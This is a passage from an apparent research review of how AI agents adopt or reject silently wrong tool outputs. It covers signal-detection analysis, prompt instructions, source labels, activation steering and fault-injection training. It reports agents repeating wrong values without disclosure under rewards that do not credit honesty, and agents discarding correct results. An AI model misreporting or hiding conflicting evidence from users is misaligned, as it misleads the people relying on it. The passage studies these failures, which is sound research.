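When an agent disagrees with the reliable tool, always accepting the tool's answer would make the agent wrong about 6% of the time, while always keeping its own answer would make it wrong about 95% of the time. But when the tool is wrong, an experimenter would still count accepting its answer as adoption, and also as an override if the agent could answer the question without the tool.

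The errors aren't always independent. With a code executor, for example, the agent writes the program, so if it misreads the task, the program's output and the agent's own answer can be wrong in the same way. A single value of $q$ is also too crude, because the same agent can be nearly perfect at small sums and poor at large powers.

An agent also has to estimate both probabilities, and tools can distort its estimates. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that search tools made agents severely overconfident, while code interpreters made their confidence more accurate. Telling the agent how reliable a tool is may not be enough. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged texts after the prompt stated a base rate. Models without post-training adjusted too little for it, and two of the post-trained models adjusted more than the benchmark called for.

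### Tests in which the tool always fails

The code executor in the experiments by Yang and colleagues misprints every number. One could object that this overstates the problem, because real code executors almost never do this and an agent is right to trust them. The objection is partly right. Each problem is a separate run, so the agent can't learn that the executor also failed on the other 299, and $r$ is still close to 1 from its position.

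However, the agent isn't limited to general reliability. A run can contain a specific cue that something is wrong, and a cue changes the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{tool right})}{P(\text{agent right})} = \frac{r(1-q)}{q(1-r)} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{tool right})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{tool wrong})}$$

With $r = 0.99$ and $q = 0.85$, the odds before any cue are about 17.5 to 1 in favour of the tool. Suppose the agent makes a rough estimate that rejects 60% of wrong results and 2% of correct ones. If the estimate rejects the tool's result, the odds fall by a factor of 30, to about 0.6 to 1, and the agent should prefer its own answer. This assumes that the estimate's errors are independent of those in the agent's full answer. A program that prints 2 + 2 as 3.76 would be far stronger evidence of a faulty tool, since a working executor practically never does that.

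Some models use such cues without rejecting good results. Gemma-4-31B adopted none of the mild code errors with a reversed sign, and it got every problem right when the executor worked. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 43.8% of the sign-reversed results, although it solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool. The general reliability of code executors is a poor reason to accept a negative result for a power of a positive number, though it is a much better reason to accept a logarithm that is 1% too high.

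A fairer test would vary how often the tool fails and see whether agents adjust. Adeniji and colleagues used a calculator that failed in 15% of calls, which is closer to this than a tool that always fails, but they tested only that rate.

### Better detection or more suspicion

Suppose an agent rejects 80% of wrong tool outputs and 20% of correct ones. After a prompt change, it rejects 95% of wrong outputs and 50% of correct ones. Its detection rate has risen by 15 points, but it may be no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

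Signal detection theory separates these two things. It assumes that each return gives the agent some amount of evidence that the return is wrong, and that the agent rejects the return when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Wrong returns produce more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their averages. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which applies the theory to people trying to identify AI-written answers, calculates it from the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

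$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of wrong returns the agent rejects, $F$ is the share of correct returns it rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the two versions of the agent,

$$z(0.80) - z(0.20) \approx 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, \qquad z(0.95) - z(0.50) \approx 1.64 + 0 = 1.64.$$

The new prompt made the agent more suspicious and, if anything, slightly worse at telling correct tool outputs from wrong ones. Language models behave roughly as the theory assumes. In *Represented but misread*, deliberate changes to models' response bias mainly moved the criterion, while sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The paper also concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so a new prompt can easily shift it.

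More suspicion can still be worthwhile. The second version catches 15 more of every 100 wrong returns but also rejects 30 more of every 100 correct ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it is better only when more than two thirds of returns are wrong. If 1% are wrong, it is better only when accepting a wrong return does at least about 200 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That could be true of a large bank transfer, where a false rejection means only a second lookup, but not of most searches.

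Kraishan's detection rates for real agents, 58.8% for plausible wrong values and 26.8% for clean trials, give a rough estimate of 0.84 for $d'$. For explicit errors, the estimate is about 1.98. The simulated services produced errors of their own, so some of the alarms in clean trials were justified and the true sensitivity is probably somewhat higher.

### Three instructions, with correct and wrong returns

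Yang and colleagues tested three prompt additions on six models. "Compare" told the agent to compare the tool's return with its own knowledge and the task's limits. "Verify" told it to respond to a conflict with one different check designed to find evidence against the return, instead of just repeating the call. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting evidence to the user and explain which claim it used.

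They tested each instruction with correct returns and with plausible wrong ones. In the table, "correct" is the percentage of right answers when the tool worked or, for the sub-agent, the percentage of summaries that included the true main claim. "Adopted" is the adoption rate when the return was wrong.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, correct | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
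| Search, adopted | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, correct | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adopted | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code, correct | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code, adopted | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

In search, these adoption rates partly depend on which questions exposed the agent to the wrong answer. Among questions that exposed it both with and without the instruction, adoption fell by 5.3 points with Compare, 4.0 with Verify and 2.9 with Disclose.

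In search, almost all the accuracy lost under Compare comes from Qwen3-30B, which dropped from 90.7% to 71.5% with correct search results. No other model lost even a full point. Qwen probably skipped many searches rather than rejecting correct results. In the runs with wrong results, it received the planted answer on 90% of questions without Compare and 49% with it. It answers 42.3% of the questions correctly without searching, so skipping the search on four questions in ten would lower its accuracy to about 71%. For the other five models, Compare lowered adoption by an average of 4.7 points with almost no loss of accuracy, though most of the drop in adoption came from GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer.

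Verify improved discrimination more consistently. It reduced adoption with all three tools, and accuracy with correct returns stayed the same or rose slightly. But the effect was small in search, where GPT-5.4-nano didn't benefit at all.

For code, Compare and Verify each cut adoption by about a quarter, and the agents still got nearly every problem right when the executor worked. An agent can wrongly reject a correct output and still solve the problem itself, but these six models solve only about 86% of the problems alone, so frequent rejections would probably have caused more errors. The best instruction varied by model. Compare cut GPT-5.4-mini's adoption from 48.8% to 23.7%, while Verify barely helped. For GPT-5.4-nano, Verify cut adoption from 60.4% to 31.3%, and Compare had a much smaller effect.

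With the sub-agent, Compare lowered adoption of false claims for novels from 33.0% to 11.4%, but it also reduced the share of summaries containing the true claim from 60.0% to 49.5%. It made little difference to either rate for papers published after the models' training, where the models had no knowledge of their own to compare with.

Disclose did the least to help agents tell true claims from false ones, and it made one model, Muse Glimmer, more likely to accept both. Muse Glimmer's summaries included 83.1% of the sub-agent's true claims, up from 75.1%, and 61.5% of the false ones, up from 49.9%. However, Disclose was meant to inform users, and these results don't show how often agents gave the requested explanation.

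A general reminder to check tool outputs may be too weak to improve detection of wrong ones. Kraishan added a line asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each output, and their detection didn't change. Larger gains from warnings are hard to interpret unless the models are also tested on correct outputs. The disclaimer from 2024 made smaller models reject many correct outputs, and the ToolMaze hint was never tested on fault-free tasks.

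### Source and reliability labels

A tool's provider could also label each output. Yang and colleagues added either a source or a reliability rating to search results that contained a wrong answer, and told the same six models to take this label into account. The changes in the table cover only questions on which the agent saw the wrong answer both with and without the label.

| Label | Adoption rate (%) | Change (points) |
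|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | |
| Wikipedia | 72.4 | −1.7 |
| Reuters | 72.2 | −1.8 |
| Reddit | 72.0 | −2.2 |
| X | 71.1 | −3.0 |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5 | −2.5 |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8 | −2.2 |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7 | −0.4 |
| Low reliability | 70.3 | −4.0 |
| High reliability | 74.9 | +0.7 |

Only the changes for X and "low" remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models hardly distinguished Reuters from Reddit, and a rating of 0.10, which should mean the result is usually wrong, lowered adoption by only 2.5 points.

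Some of the effect came from the instruction rather than the label. GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81.4% of wrong answers with no label, and between 67% and 75% when the instruction came with any label, including "high". When the labels appeared without the instruction, it adopted between 78% and 83%, and no label had a significant average effect across the six models.

This experiment can't show whether labels help agents tell correct results from wrong ones, because every labelled result was wrong. Labels could help in principle, since an accurate label gives the agent new information about a particular result. But changing the label from "high" to "low" reduced adoption by only 4.4 points, so agents would still accept about 70% of wrong answers even if the provider correctly labelled every one "low". The experiment also didn't measure how many correct answers agents would reject because of a mistaken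 "low" label.

### Activation steering

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. Activation steering changes these numbers as the model writes, without changing the prompt or retraining the model.

Yang and colleagues first tested whether a model's activations differ after correct and wrong code results. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, on runs in which the agent had accepted the result. For all three models, the probe ranked a wrong result as more suspicious than a correct one at least 99% of the time. The activations therefore contained information that could distinguish wrong results from correct ones, even when the model accepted the wrong value. This is weaker evidence that the models internally recognised an error, because the probe may have relied on superficial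 differences, such as an impossible sign.

For steering, they used 200 problems to find the average difference between activations after wrong and correct results. This gives a direction $u$, scaled to length 1. On the other 100 problems, they changed each activation $h$ in three layers, from the first tool return onwards, to

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g\, u,$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two groups' averages along $u$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the state that usually follows a wrong result. The table shows percentages of the 100 problems.

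| Model | Strength $\alpha$ | Correct, working executor | Adopted, faulty executor | Correct, faulty executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100 | 58 | 23 |
| | 0.25 | 100 | 45 | 29 |
| | 0.5 | 99 | 40 | 18 |
| | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100 | 28 | 17 |
| | 0.25 | 99 | 25 | 7 |
| | 0.5 | 95 | 29 | 7 |
| | 1 | 24 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100 | 46 | 28 |
| | 0.25 | 99 | 42 | 29 |
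| | 0.5 | 96 | 39 | 28 |
| | 1 | 87 | 31 | 27 |

At the last setting for Qwen3-30B, adoption of wrong results fell to 3%, but the model could no longer solve most problems even with a working executor, so the adoption rate can be misleading on its own. At a strength of 0.25, the model adopted 13 fewer wrong results and lost no accuracy when the results were correct, but it solved only six more problems. In the other cases it gave a different wrong answer. The gain of six problems in a hundred could also be due to chance.

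The other two models gained little or nothing. But when the researchers reversed the direction, at a strength of −0.5, Gemma-4-31B solved 36% of the problems when using the faulty executor, up from 17%, although its adoption rate hardly changed. The direction evidently doesn't correspond to doubt alone.

Steering of this kind should mainly shift the agent's overall balance between trusting and doubting tools, because it adds the same numbers whether the result is right or wrong. A developer could instead use the probe to decide when the agent should check a result, since the probe detects a difference between right and wrong results. This use is untested here, and a probe trained on multiplied numbers might miss other kinds of fault.

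### Agents that ignore correct returns

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures the opposite mistake, failing to use a tool result that should be used. The benchmark, released in July 2026, has 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In each task that needs a tool, the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, and the model should use the returned value. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, did so in 86.33% of tasks. The table gives percentages for six of the models. "Ignored" covers tasks in which the agent called the tool but didn't use the result.

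| Model | Used the result properly | Never called the tool | Ignored the result | Called a tool unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 98.4 |

Most models failed mainly by not calling the tool, as Qwen3-30B probably did with the Compare instruction. Once they had a result, they seldom ignored it. GPT-5.4-mini ignored results in 5.5% of these tasks but adopted 72.0% of the wrong search answers in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so it seems to err mostly by accepting wrong results.

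The 70B Llama model's problem looks more like poor discrimination than the constant tool calling Soni attributes to the Llama models. It called a tool in 76% of the tasks that needed one and 78% of those that didn't, which gives a $d'$ of about zero. (Invalid calls count as no call, so it may have tried more often.) It also ignored more correct results here than all but one other model, and it used by far the most wrong results in Adeniji and colleagues' word-problem experiment. A different threshold wouldn't fix both mistakes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which separates the two in models' decisions to act, found a narrower weakness. Models held back when an action was plainly unneeded or couldn't work, but tended to accept one that went a step too far in the right direction.

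ToolFailBench rewards agents for accepting tool results, even though the results are invented values that conflict with the model's memory. Fault-injection studies count the same behaviour against an agent. Both standards can be right if the agent considers what kind of fact the tool has returned. It should accept a current share price over the one it remembers, but a search result shouldn't change its answer about which animal first orbited the Earth. It is therefore surprising that agents ignored results most often in finance, where the median rate among the 17 models other than Llama was 12.2%, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. A simple program produced both figures, and it sometimes failed to recognise answers that paraphrased the result.

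Maths agents also reject correct results from their own code. In one problem from *When to Trust Tools?*, the code returned the right answer, 17, but the model reasoned its way to 18 and submitted that. Such mistakes made up at least 15% of the wrong answers for every combination of model and benchmark the researchers examined. Their remedy uses token probabilities to calculate how confident the model was in the code it wrote. If confidence is above a set threshold, the application tells the model to accept the output; otherwise, the model has to reconsider both its reasoning and its code. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models.

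The method can improve discrimination because confidence tends to be lower for bad programs than for good ones. But the executor always worked in these tests. Confidence in a program doesn't show whether the executor prints its result correctly, so if the executor had a silent fault, the method would probably lead the agent to accept a wrong number whenever its code was good.

### Passages that contradict the model

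Researchers studying faithfulness to context, meaning how closely a model follows a passage in its prompt, faced the same trade-off before most of the tool experiments. A model that always follows the passage is perfectly faithful, but it repeats every error in the passage. Yang and colleagues trace studies of conflicts between passages and models' knowledge back to at least 2021.

In *ClashEval* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed correct passages about equally often, but Claude Opus followed only about half as many wrong ones. If not following a passage counts as rejecting it, $d'$ is about 1.0 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Claude Opus, so Claude Opus was better at telling correct passages from wrong ones. The calibrated correction based on token probabilities made GPT-4o and Llama-3 follow fewer wrong passages but also fewer correct ones, so at least part of its effect was to shift the models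 towards their own answers.

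## Training agents on runs with injected faults

Prompts, labels and steering leave a model's weights unchanged. Developers can also train the model further on runs that contain faults, hoping it will learn to handle them without special instructions.

### How such training works

One method starts with a run in which the agent succeeded. In the refund example, the developer changes the converter's output from 441.60 euros to 414.60 and discards everything after that point. The developer then adds a continuation in which the agent notices that 414.60 is less than nine tenths of 480, does the multiplication itself and tells the user about the conflict. This continuation can come from a person, a stronger model or one of the model's own successful attempts. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce it. The training loss should include only the agent's text, because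 otherwise the model also learns to predict the converter's wrong number.

In reinforcement learning, the agent writes its own continuations and receives a score, called a reward, for each. A common version, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task. This can easily happen with silent faults. If an agent overcomes a fault in one attempt out of ten, a group of four attempts will all fail about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$).

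### Five methods tested on search

Yang and colleagues trained models on factual questions with synthetic search results, then tested them on the 418 FreshQA questions.

| Method | Training data | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct results | 194 successful runs | Imitate the runs |
| Fine-tuning with recoveries | The same 194 runs, plus 64 that resisted a wrong result | Imitate the runs |
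| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 327 pairs of responses to the same wrong result | Prefer the response that resists it |
| GRPO | 452 questions, each with correct and altered results | Answer correctly |
| Distillation | 599 to 1,200 examples, with 10%, 25% or 80% altered | Match a teacher model's token probabilities |

The next table covers the first four methods. It gives percentages for the untrained models and changes in percentage points after training.

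| Model and measure | Untrained | Correct runs only | With recoveries | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, adoption | 83.1 | −1.2 | −4.5 | −4.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, accuracy with correct results | 92.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, adoption | 68.8 | +12.1 | +9.7 | −1.4 | +2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy with correct results | 94.5 | −11.0 | −8.9 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B, adoption | 67.2 | −6.1 | +4.4 | −1.1 | +0.8 |
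| Gemma-4-31B, accuracy with correct results | 95.5 | −7.2 | −3.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues call the gains limited, which somewhat overstates them. Only DPO lowered adoption for all three models, and Qwen3-30B still adopted 78% of the wrong answers afterwards. GRPO did not clearly change adoption for any model. The untrained GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81.4% of wrong answers in the main experiment but 68.8% in this one, which used stored search results. This difference between test setups is larger than any effect of training in the table.

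Fine-tuning reduced accuracy the most. Qwen3-30B, which had generated all the examples, lost little, while the other two models lost between 4 and 11 points. Imitating another model's style may have disrupted them. DPO also used Qwen's responses and did much less harm, but its learning rate was one-twentieth of fine-tuning's.

GRPO avoided this problem because each model trained on its own answers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so in many groups every attempt may have earned the same reward, which would have provided no training signal. Training may also have taught agents to follow the majority of search results, since only one of the five results was wrong in a quarter of the altered examples. That strategy would not work in the test, where the editing removed the right answer from all the results.

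Distillation, which they tried only on Gemma-4-12B, went worst. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain. The model seems to have searched much less. After training on 80% altered examples, it saw the planted answer on 91 questions, down from 359. If it searched about a quarter as often and otherwise answered from memory, where it is right 45.5% of the time, its accuracy would be

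$$0.253 \times 93.1 + 0.747 \times 45.5 \approx 57.5,$$

close to the actual 58.6%. Each training example began after the search results had arrived, so the model never practised deciding to search.

### Training on announced errors

Other projects report much larger gains, but mostly with faults that produce an error message. For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) built over 50,000 training runs, about 80% of them with faults. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, such as waiting and retrying after a timeout, or stopping and explaining the problem after a refused permission. The paper lists "silent failure" as a possible form of fault but gives no example. Every fault in its printed catalogue either comes with an error message or visibly breaks the expected format.

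The trained agent also uses a bank of more than 55 failures while it works. When it detects an error, it looks up the most similar case and follows the recovery listed there. The table shows the percentage of faults that agents recovered from.

| Model | Untrained | Trained, no lookup | Trained, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
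| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

Training alone adds 27 to 38 points, and the lookup adds another 15 to 31. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may favour agents that recover the way GPT-5 would. The lookup depends on having an error to match, so the agent has nothing to look up when a converter returns a wrong amount, such as 414.60 euros, without an error message.

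In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to recover from their own mistakes. When the agent makes a bad call during training, a second model writes an error message, for example that a parameter "expects value OPEN", and the agent practises several recoveries from that point. The tools work correctly, so this isn't training on faulty tools. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-8B scored 42.75% after ordinary GRPO, 44.00% when every bad call in training got the same general message, and 46.75% when the messages were specific. Most of the gain therefore depended on messages that identified the problem, and a silent fault produces no such message.

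The simulator used to train *ParaAgent* (2026) injects rate limits and network failures, which are also announced. ToolGym, by Xi and colleagues (2026), concerns recovery from failures partway through a run. Zhu and colleagues mention ToolGym among other benchmarks but don't say whether its failures were announced.

An agent trained to recover from error messages may not handle silent faults well. With an error message, the agent doesn't have to detect the fault itself, so the training mainly teaches it what to do next. In ToolMaze, agents did far worse with silent faults than with error messages, even when repeating the call would have fixed the problem in both cases. Some habits learned from error messages might still help with silent faults. After an error in a file-handling task, the agent trained by Zhang and colleagues searched for the file's actual location before trying again. The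 same search would expose a false success message, but only if the agent checked without an error to prompt it.

### Training that includes silent faults

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that such training can help. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on customer-service tasks for a shop, with six kinds of announced error and three silent faults (partial data, outdated values and wrong facts). The agent could recover by retrying in some tasks and had to switch tools in others, while some tasks were impossible.

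During training, the agent's prompt included notes on substitute tools, rules for retrying and checking, and how often recovery had worked after each kind of error. Training raised the success rate from 20.1% to 26.4% on 402 new tasks with faults and no notes in the prompt. The success rate without faults stayed at about 64%. The table shows the success rate, in percent, for some of the fault types.

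| Fault | Untrained | Untrained, with notes | Trained, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Partial data | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Outdated value | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| Wrong fact | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

The notes helped greatly with announced errors but, if anything, hurt when a fact was silently wrong. Training more than made up for that loss. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one training run of a small model, and it measures whether the agent completed tasks, not whether it detected wrong outputs or adopted them. An agent that had only learned to repeat its calls would also do better, since many of the faults affected a single call. The higher starting scores for silent faults don't mean the agent noticed them more easily. An announced error blocked the action, while a silent fault let it go ahead and changed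 only what the agent saw, which may not have mattered to the task.

### How much of the training should be faulty

The studies made very different choices.

| Training | Share with faults | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vuddanti and colleagues | 80% of runs | Mostly or entirely announced |
| Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning with recoveries | 25% of runs | Silent |
| Yang and colleagues, GRPO | 50% of examples | Silent |
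| Chen and colleagues | 40% chance per call, up to five times a run, plus blocked tools | Both |

Too many faults can disrupt learning of the task itself. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) injected messages saying that a tool was unavailable. When up to 5% of calls failed during training, a 3-billion-parameter model did about as well on fault-free tests as it did when trained without injected faults. At 10%, training became slower and less stable, and test scores fell.

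With silent faults, the share also affects how much evidence the agent learns to require before it rejects a return. Take the rough estimate from the previous section, which rejects 60% of wrong results and 2% of correct ones. If half of all returns are wrong, the odds are 30 to 1 that a rejected result really is wrong. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the odds are

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.60}{0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.3,$$

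so about three quarters of the rejected results are correct. An agent that learned in the first setting to discard every suspicious result would discard far too many in the second. Learning to check again, rather than to discard, would make this mistake much cheaper.

Mixing in correct returns helps only if some of them contradict the model's memory. Otherwise, the model can succeed in training by always trusting its memory. The tasks in ToolFailBench would be useful training examples because they require the agent to accept correct returns that contradict its memory.

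### Faults that were absent from training

An agent might also learn to recognise the program that injects the faults. For instance, it could learn the phrasing of the model that rewrites search results, and then miss errors written by anyone else. Developers can test for this by using some kinds of fault only in the evaluation.

Vuddanti and colleagues report that their agents kept 95.2% of their recovery performance on unfamiliar tools. But the paper's detailed figures for unseen errors match its main results almost exactly for all four models, so it is unclear whether those figures come from a separate test.

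*AgentRobustBench* (2026) compared an agent trained with working tools to one trained under varied disturbances, and discussed the result as a case of transfer. On tests with temporary errors, the first agent failed 808 times and the second 702. The second agent gave up less often but made slightly more wrong calls (about 462, compared with 428), so it had learned to keep trying more than to work out what was wrong. The temporary errors were probably easy to notice, since agents often told the user that the tool seemed to have failed.

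There is little evidence on whether training against silent faults transfers to other tools or other kinds of fault. Yang and colleagues used new questions but tested the trained models only on search, so their results don't show whether an agent trained to resist false search results would also question a code executor's output. Chen and colleagues trained an agent on shop tasks and tested it on airline tasks, where it improved by 2.7 points without notes, but the kinds of fault were the same as in training.

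### Rewarding disclosure

None of the reinforcement-learning methods described here rewards the agent for telling the user about a fault. Yang and colleagues' GRPO reward gives a corrected answer 1 with or without a warning. An agent that doesn't know the answer gets 0 whether it repeats the wrong value or admits that it can't confirm the value, so the reward doesn't encourage honesty. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for stopping on impossible tasks because they feared that agents would learn to give up too early.

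A reward for warnings needs a penalty for false alarms. Suppose a justified warning earns $b$, a warning about a correct return costs $c$, and a share $f$ of the training runs is faulty. An agent that always warns then earns, on average,

$$bf - c(1-f)$$

from its warnings. This is negative only if $c > bf/(1-f)$. With faults in half of the runs, the penalty must exceed the reward. With faults in a tenth of them, it only has to exceed a ninth of the reward. Researchers can tell justified warnings from false alarms because they know which returns they altered.

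### Whether ordinary training teaches acceptance

Most agents are trained with tools that work, which plausibly teaches them to accept whatever a tool returns. If the output is always right, checking it earns no extra reward, and can even lower the reward when the training penalises long runs. Chen and colleagues, for example, deducted 2% for each step after the twelfth.

There is little direct evidence for this. In the closest test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 194 runs with correct search results. Adoption rose by 12.1 points for GPT-OSS-20B, as the hypothesis predicts, but fell by 6.1 for Gemma-4-31B and hardly changed for Qwen3-30B. Adding examples of resistance, which should have lowered adoption further, instead moved Gemma's change from −6.1 to +4.4. Imitating Qwen's runs may have influenced these results more than the reliability of the tools did.

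The models trusted a number more when it came from a code executor than when the same number came from a user. This also fits the hypothesis, but it has other possible explanations, as discussed earlier. Vuddanti and colleagues blame agents' brittleness on training that contains only successful runs. Their results show that practice with errors helps, but it would help whether earlier training caused the brittleness or just never corrected it.

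A proper test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with tools that always work and one with tools that occasionally fail silently. Researchers would then compare both copies with the original model on adoption, override and false rejection. If the copy trained on working tools adopted more wrong values than the original, including on items that both could answer without tools, ordinary training would be at least part of the cause.
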